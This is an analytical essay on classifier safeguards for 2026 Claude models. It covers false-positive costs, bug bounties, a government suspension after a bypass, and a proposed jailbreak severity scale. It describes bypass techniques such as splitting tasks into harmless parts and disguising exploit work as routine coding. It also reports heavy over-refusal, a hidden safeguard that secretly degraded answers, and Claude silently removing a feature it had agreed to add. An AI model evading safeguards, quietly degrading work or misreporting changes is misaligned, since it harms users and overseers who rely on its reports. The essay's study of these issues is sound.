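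Most of the fall in refusals came before the design changed. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with new thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe.

The evidence for greater resistance is encouraging but limited. Red-team members spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, finding one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series of tests.

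A bounty programme can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A developer who has to plan for well-resourced attackers should give more weight to the experts' result than to the programme's.

Anthropic has since adapted the design to cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as cyber-related. The system then combines the probe's result with that of a trained classifier to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

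### Narrow topics and concentrated errors

A filter covers only the topics on its list. When Anthropic trained the chemical-weapons filters, it marked questions about building bombs or hacking into hospitals as acceptable because they were outside the topic. Only the guarded model's own training could lead it to refuse those requests. Anthropic can add a topic by writing a new list and generating new examples, but each new topic adds false positives.

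Those false positives mostly affect people whose work is close to the blocked topic. The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic but by 3.4 points on users' chemistry questions. At that rate, someone who asks 20 chemistry questions has about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block. The false positive rate was 26% on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance, so some of the mistakes come from the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

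### Harmless parts and identical requests

A more capable classifier helps less when an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are harmless on their own. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software with publicly known flaws, and reported 11 possible successes. In ten of them, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them.

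Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. That judgement may not hold for harder targets, where the parts could require a very capable model. Monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the filter would also miss this approach, since no single request has to trigger it. If Anthropic blocked the parts, it would also block programmers writing fixes and tests.

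Dual-use work, which serves both attackers and defenders, is even harder to sort. IT Brief reports that Anthropic divides cyber activity into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and responds differently to each. To sort requests, the company has to find features that suggest good or bad intentions. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

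That rule will sometimes be wrong. A hospital may want to check a device whose manufacturer keeps the source code secret, and an attacker can study open-source software. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries. A wide safety margin, like the one it chose for Fable 5, puts more of the burden on defenders.

If attackers and defenders sent identical requests, a classifier threshold that stopped 90% of the attackers would also stop 90% of the defenders. Anthropic therefore directs security professionals to verified access through its Cyber Verification Program.

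## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a strong model released behind broad blocks

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling the public a kind of model it had considered too dangerous to release widely, with classifiers as safeguards. In April it had given only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released a more capable model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

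Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different classifiers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber blocks for the Glasswing partners and planned to lift the biology blocks for a few researchers. Anthropic said Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5 when no classifier triggers.

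In its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Most of the wrongful blocks in Fable 5 were therefore probably false positives.

### Release, wait or block

Anthropic's main options were to release the model without the new blocks, to keep it from the public until the classifiers were more precise, or to release it at once behind classifiers that blocked far too much. It rejected the first because of the damage attackers could do. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

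In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended releasing Fable 5 behind broad blocks, arguing that users would otherwise have had Opus 4.8, not Mythos 5. Users may wish they got the weaker model 1% of the time instead of 5%, but without the blocks they would have gotten it 100% of the time.

The break-even rule can compare all three options. Suppose users have 100 million conversations in the time it would take to improve the classifiers, and Fable 5 is worth 10 cents more per conversation than Opus 4.8. Suppose also that 100 serious attackers are active, 2% of them get past the blocks, and Fable 5's help makes an attacker 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than Opus 4.8's help would.

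| Option | Users' gain over Opus 4.8 | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the blocks | $10 million | 10 |
| Release with the blocks, 5% fallback | $9.5 million | 0.2 |
| Wait | $0 | 0 |

With these invented figures, adding the blocks gives up $500,000 of usefulness to prevent 9.8 attacks, which is worthwhile if each attack does more than about $51,000 of harm. Releasing the model behind blocks is better than waiting if each attack does less than $47.5 million of harm. Many cyberattacks do an amount of harm between those two figures.

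A biological attack could do far more damage. If one cost $1 trillion, releasing the model behind blocks would be better than waiting only if the expected number of extra attacks during the period were below about one in 105,000. A developer that accepts a 2% failure rate against ordinary hackers may therefore still need much stronger protection against biological attacks.

Waiting also costs the developer revenue, which could bias its judgement. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. These financial incentives are a reason to want outside evidence that the blocks worked, though they do not make the decision to release wrong.

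### How the margin and the fallback worked

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests that look innocent, and it also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak.

Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100, and truly dangerous requests normally score at least 60. A jailbreak lowers the score by 15 points. If the developer blocks everything above 55, the jailbreak lets through requests that would otherwise score as high as 70, including some dangerous ones. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would otherwise score up to 55, all of them probably harmless. But every honest user whose request scores between 40 and 55 then gets the weaker model, and a jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 20 points would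 still let some dangerous requests through.

The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's experimental two-stage classifier would have refused in the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. The Fable 5 classifiers also covered much more than weapons. They covered exploit writing and offensive cybersecurity work in general, and another classifier targeted distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a competing model.

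A user's loss from a false positive also depended on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered blocked requests and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their products to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The same false positive could give one person a slightly worse answer and stop another person's product from working, so *c* in the break-even rule was much higher for the second person.

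### How well the blocks held

In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress when nobody tried to evade them. One outside partner also sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

Those results provide little information about attackers who develop new techniques. In Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for weaknesses they found, participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If such discoveries occur at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours still leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is at least one per 330 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in under a week.

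AISI did better than the bounty hunters, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Mowshowitz reports that AISI took a few hours to get help with a single offensive cyber question and two days to extend the method to longer agentic tasks. Two days is longer than the roughly 7 hours AISI needed for the more resistant system in its trends report, but a determined expert could still get past the blocks.

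Anthropic aimed to make each universal jailbreak so slow and expensive to find that it could detect the attacker before the jailbreak was widely used. It did not expect to prevent every one. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Stored records let staff look for attacks spread over dozens of conversations that may each look harmless. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at this data and not to train models on it.

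Classifiers do not protect against theft of the weights. The system card says a sophisticated state attacker that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic did not think such attackers were prioritising this. If they were, the blocks would do little to stop them and would still burden ordinary biologists.

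### Why almost all of biology was off limits

Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons in earlier Claude models. It said it blocked much more in Fable 5 because it was more worried about well-funded attackers who might use the model for risky research, and because the model was better at real scientific work.

In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless type used to carry gene therapies into cells, and the test used unpublished variants developed by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

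In biological trials that Mowshowitz summarises, access to Mythos helped more than specialist knowledge. The two best teams were generalists, and the model cut the work from 580 hours to 16. These results imply a large *u*, the uplift in the break-even rule, for people without that expertise.

Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold for models that can help people with basic training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but found this much less clear than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It added the new blocks without waiting for a clear answer.

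As a result, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 at launch. Students, people trying to understand their own lab results and professional virologists all got the weaker model. Anthropic had expected this to frustrate people. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

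### What independent tests could measure

The blocks also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how four groups dealt with the blocks.

Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers had therefore blocked at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions, the share that Opus 4.8 went on to answer correctly. Fallback preserved most of the model's usefulness on these questions, but users who got only refusals lost more than a third of the correct answers. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions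 about biology and cybersecurity.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks done with tools, measures more directly what users lose when Opus 4.8 takes over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted some or all of the work. Its combined score was 22.0%.

The drop of 5.2 percentage points is between different sets of tasks, so part of it could come from the diverted tasks being harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check. It scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% in the combined comparison, which suggests that the diverted tasks were not much harder, at least for GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of all the tasks without its safeguards, the safeguards lowered its overall score by 0.8 points. That is about a ninth of its 7-point lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 15.8% on the tasks that Fable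 5 completed alone.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because the evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If 35% of the scores had come from diverted tasks, the combined score would have been about 21.0%, so the published figures probably do not all group the tasks in the same way. Running the same tasks on the model with and without classifiers would be a cleaner test, but outsiders did not have access to Mythos 5.

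The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions for 30 days. The same retention requirement could deter a hospital or law firm with confidential data, even if no classifier blocked its requests. The break-even rule includes this loss only if the developer adds the value lost by customers who stay away.

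### The limit that users could not see

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic also disclosed a safeguard that would make the model less effective without telling the user. It would apply to requests that seemed to involve frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large language models or designing AI chips. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it wrote, or using a small amount of additional training. In the original text, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

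Anthropic said it worried that competitors might use Claude to build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that wouldn't stop the companies most willing to break them. Mowshowitz says the main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts does little.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is "categorically misaligned AI" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying the user. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it had not used them for AI research.

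Others objected to the aim as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limit would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolies.

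Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised, admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and wrongly catch very few people.

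The reasoning is sound but limited. An attacker who can see which requests are blocked can compare many of them, work out where the classifier's boundary is, and stay just inside it. The developer then has to widen the safety margin, which blocks more honest users. If the block is hidden, an attacker who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the safeguard caused it or the model wasn't good enough. For this reason, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible could lead to more false positives.

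But a hidden safeguard lowers *f*, the rate of wrongful blocks, while raising *c*, the harm from each one. An engineer who sees a block can try another tool, but one who doesn't may spend days building on deliberately weakened advice. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so the developer is less likely to find its mistakes. Secrecy also offers less protection against a well-equipped AI company, which can test the code it gets back and compare it with another model's.

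Suspicion adds a further cost, which falls on people the safeguard never touches. Mowshowitz argued that a safeguard that triggers on 0.03% of queries but makes people worry about 3% of them is worse than a visible one that triggers on 0.3%. If *d* is the share of conversations in which users distrust the answer, and *k* is the cost of checking it, the left side of the break-even rule becomes

*N* × (*f* × *c* + *d* × *k*)

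Suppose there are 100 million conversations, and checking an answer takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If a hidden safeguard worries users enough to check an answer in 3% of conversations, the checking costs $1.5 million, before counting any answers the safeguard weakens. A visible safeguard that wrongly blocked 0.3% of conversations, at $1 each, would cost $300,000. The hidden safeguard is cheaper only if almost nobody worries about it, and a developer who discloses it in a public document can't expect that.

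Mowshowitz also noted that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users cannot see, for example through training that discourages sexual or violent content. Under the Fable 5 limit, however, the model would appear to cooperate while Anthropic deliberately made the model's help worse. Making the limit visible addressed the objection to this hidden degradation but not Howard's objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, and Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

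### The August revision of the biology blocks

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a version that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By then, users had had access to Fable 5 for other subjects for about 40 days, not counting a suspension in June. They would have missed those days of access if Anthropic had delayed the release until the new classifier was ready.

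To retrain the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and blocked topics, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. The new version was better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, so Anthropic could narrow the safety margin. Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give health professionals more help with clinical work.

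Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no comparable figure for attacks. If the old classifier had mostly been catching homework and health questions, fallbacks could fall by 85% with almost no loss of resistance. The reduction would be much less impressive if the new classifier also missed disguised attacks more often.

Fable 5 continued to hand off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use it for much of their work. In these fields, harmless and harmful research often involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore offered these researchers vetted access.

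The number of blocks can fall much faster than their total cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that 85 of every 100 blocked requests are everyday questions for which the weaker model's answer is worth 10 cents less, and the other 15 come from professionals who each lose $10. Unblocking the 85 everyday questions saves $8.50 of the $158.50 total, or about 5%. A developer should therefore report the remaining blocks by type of work as well as in total.

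By August the fallback model had also improved. Blocked requests now went to Claude Opus 5, which outperformed Fable 5 on some tests of office work and of reasoning about images and text, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). This made false positives less of a problem for users, and Anthropic said Opus 5 still did not match Fable 5's biological capability.

### The dispute over Fable 5.2

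Anthropic kept the same arrangement for later models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one model with two versions, a generally available one behind cyber and biology safeguards and a less restricted one for vetted organisations. Two weeks later, developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging AI research again.

The dispute began on 24 November, when Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post drew 2.5 million views, according to *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026). Other developers said Claude had scrambled data, run the wrong code or refused jobs that other models accepted. One said he had reproduced the problem in his own training run, and compared Claude's results with those of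 Google's Gemini Neon.

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company degraded answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds to a user. But *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Arbus said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. These included work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Arbus said Fable 5.2 was about as capable in these skills as the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

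A limit on skills is harder to bypass than a classifier, because rewording a request does not give the model knowledge it lacks. The limit also affects everyone who needs the skill, including university researchers and people trying to make AI cheaper to run. Because the model does not have to judge who is asking, this loss of usefulness does not show up as false positives. If Arbus is right about Opus 5.5, the loss is the difference between the two models on this work, and a user can avoid paying extra by choosing Opus.

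Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. In one example, Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, wanted the service to filter people by race and estimated IQ. According to his records, Claude appeared to agree to add a racial preference, then removed it without reporting the change. Some users thought Claude was right to object to such a product. But a model that objects should tell the user, because a silent change leaves the user with the same problem as June's hidden safeguard, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

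The public evidence does not establish deliberate sabotage. AI agents often make mistakes in long research projects, and a few bad runs cannot show whether a hidden rule, a missing skill or chance caused them. Schirano said Claude would admit to a mistake when challenged, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about how its developer trained it. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, made one of the best-known complaints, calling the behaviour "terrible", but then explained that the criticism was aimed at Anthropic's defence against distillation.

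Developers could test the accusation by giving Claude pairs of programming tasks that need the same code, with one described as frontier AI research and the other as ordinary scientific computing. Graders would compare the code without knowing which description Claude was given. If they consistently find the AI research version worse over hundreds of pairs, the topic is affecting the quality of the code. If both versions are equally weak, Claude more likely lacks the skill. Anthropic could make its side of the dispute easier to check by publishing Fable 5.2's scores on the skills it limited alongside Opus 5.5's scores.

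## The Fable 5 bypass report: a government suspension and a stricter filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad blocks, but researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them, and their findings reached the White House. Three days after the release, a US government order took the model off the market. It returned on 1 July 2026 with a stricter filter that also blocked harmless programming work more often. The break-even rule could not settle the dispute during the suspension because it requires an estimate of uplift, and Anthropic and the government did not agree on one.

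### How the suspension came about

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on Thursday 11 June that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, according to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. The order covered people abroad, non-citizens in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

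Accounts of that Friday differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. Amodei reportedly argued in calls with them that the bypass was narrow. The 90-minute deadline and the hours of calls are compatible, but the Fortune source and Sacks disagree about whether the company knew of the government's concern.

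An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised that suspicion with the company.

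On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after its users had gone without it for 19 days.

### How much the bypass gave away

The bypass presented security work to the model as routine programming. Amazon's researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, *u* in the break-even rule was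 close to zero for everything in Amazon's report.

Katie Moussouris, an outside security researcher, reached a similar view. She wrote that Amazon's team had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team also had to do several steps by hand to turn the model's output into test scripts. "That is not a guardrail bypass," Moussouris argued, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day.

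AISI's own jailbreak was more worrying, though most of the public argument was about Amazon's result. AISI sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task using tools. This was closer to the kind of failure the blocks existed to prevent, since the model was acting for an attacker rather than repairing code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was not clear whether AISI's work had influenced the order.

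### Acting before the severity is known

Even if Amazon's examples were harmless, the government had a reason to take them seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too great a cyber risk to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public version might carry much of the same risk. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not worry the government in the same way because none exceeded the capability of Mythos. On this view, officials should judge a failed safeguard by the capabilities it was meant to block, because the first few outputs to get past it are a poor guide to those capabilities.

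The government could act under export-control law. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argues that these controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also limited, because Amazon's team worked with flaws that were already public or that it had planted. The comparison shows that those flaws were easy to find, but not whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only it could find. To learn that, testers would have to try the bypass on much harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it reached that conclusion after working on the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, whereas officials had about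 a day to decide on the suspension.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act first. Let *q* be the probability that a newly reported bypass is serious, *L* the expected harm per day if it is, and *S* the cost per day of taking the model away. Suspension is worthwhile while

*q* × *L* > *S*

Suppose people have 2 million conversations a day with the model, and each is worth 10 cents more than it would be with the next-best model. Suspension then costs $200,000 a day. If a serious bypass would do $10 million of harm a day, officials should suspend the model whenever they think there is more than a 2% chance that the bypass is serious, even if they are almost sure the report is a false alarm.

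The same calculation limits how long a suspension should last. If three days of testing bring *q* down to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $50,000 a day, well below the cost of suspension. Suspending the model for those three days would have cost $600,000. Keeping it offline for another 16 days would add $3.2 million and prevent only $800,000 of expected harm. The calculation therefore supports suspending a model before anyone knows how severe a bypass is, but also determining the severity quickly.

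These figures leave out some important harms. The order took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to defend important software, so some flaws probably went unfixed for longer. British hospitals and companies had also been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, and politicians in Britain and France took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would be less open with the government in future. If he is right, officials will learn of the next bypass later, or not at all. Dean Ball, who had also criticised Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, called the move "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or being extremely hawkish.

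The order was also a poor fit for the problem. It restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could still have used the bypass. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to send all security-related programming requests to Opus 4.8 until the tests were finished. That would have blocked the reported bypass while leaving Fable 5 available for writing, research and most other work.

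### The stricter filter and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

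If the filter blocks one technique 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent tries still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker can also look for a different disguise, which the 99% figure does not cover. The figure shows that Anthropic closed the reported route, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 became much harder to manipulate in general.

The stricter classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Critics had predicted something like this. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, written a week into the suspension, argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive skill so finely, so Anthropic would have to either stop blocking similar requests or remove much of Fable 5's ability to code. Moussouris also thought that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. Anthropic found a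 middle course, but it gave no figure for the extra false positives, so outsiders could not tell how close it had come to removing much of the model's coding ability.

When the model returned, some users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group showed within a day that Fable 5's weights had not changed. The classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

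Part of the difficulty comes from how Anthropic defines a dangerous request. In a fuller account of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because this helps defenders, but aims to block the discovery of flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Two programmers can send the same request about different files, one with an obvious mistake and the other with a flaw that only a top expert would notice. A classifier that reads the request cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to block some of the easy ones to stop the hard ones.

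The value of the new filter depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose it sends an extra 1% of conversations to Opus 4.8, and each affected user loses 10 cents of value. Over 100 million conversations, the filter would cost users $100,000, while keeping Fable 5 offline would cost them $10 million. If the government would not lift the controls without the filter, users were much better off with it. The filter is harder to justify as a safeguard. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, blocking the technique prevented almost no attacks and wasn't worth even $100,000. The filter is easier to defend if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws. Programmers also bore nearly all of the loss, and 10 cents per block is probably too low for them because Fable 5's advantage is large in programming.

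### A score for the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to resolve partly because companies and officials had no shared way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

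The score combines four judgements:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models. It is another name for uplift.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once someone has it.
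- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could come across the technique or work it out.

Scorers add up the four numbers to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

Consider two invented bypasses. The first gets a model to explain how to exploit one recently reported flaw in one brand of router, slightly faster than public tools would allow. It takes dozens of carefully worded prompts, and the researcher who found it has told only the developer. The second is a single pattern of wording that makes the model write expert-quality attacks on most kinds of software. It usually works by the third try, and a small private forum is passing it around. For simplicity, suppose scorers can give up to 4 points for each judgement:

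| | Router bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 16 | 2 | 13 |

The router bypass scores no points for breadth because it works on only one flaw. Its total would be near the bottom of the scale, and the developer could fix it as part of its routine work. The universal bypass would score near the top. If someone posted it publicly, its discoverability score would rise to 4 and its total to 15, even though the technique had not changed.

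A jailbreak can also become less severe with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's bypass would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report.

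A drawback of adding the numbers is that a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and full marks for everything else would total 13, the same as the universal bypass in the table, though it gives attackers little they did not already have. The break-even rule multiplies its terms, so a small uplift shrinks the whole right side.

Scorers can also raise the final level above the provisional one, but they can never lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if a single output was dangerous enough by itself. This rule makes sense if the only aim is to avoid missing a serious jailbreak, but a developer that widens its filter in response to every inflated score will block too many harmless requests.

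The scale would not have settled the argument on 12 June, because scoring capability gain requires the tests that Anthropic spent two weeks on. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures for the worst jailbreaks only once it has confirmed their severity, and the government acted before then. A rule for the days between a report and its confirmation would help, such as treating a new bypass as broad until someone has tried it on hard targets. Anthropic has at least shortened those days by setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and by inviting outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

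### Looser rules in Fable 5.1

Over the summer, Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code, starting with Claude Opus 5. According to its system card, Opus 5 is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, so this was a cautious way to begin. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled binaries, because attackers more commonly search those.

Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, extended the rule to a much stronger model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code, so much of the work that drew objections to Fable 5 in June was open to everyone by September. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or examine binaries still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer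 false positives and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

Anthropic also published a comparison that outsiders could not make for Fable 5, with the same model tested behind the safeguards and without them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks, the results that paddo reproduces are:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
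| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

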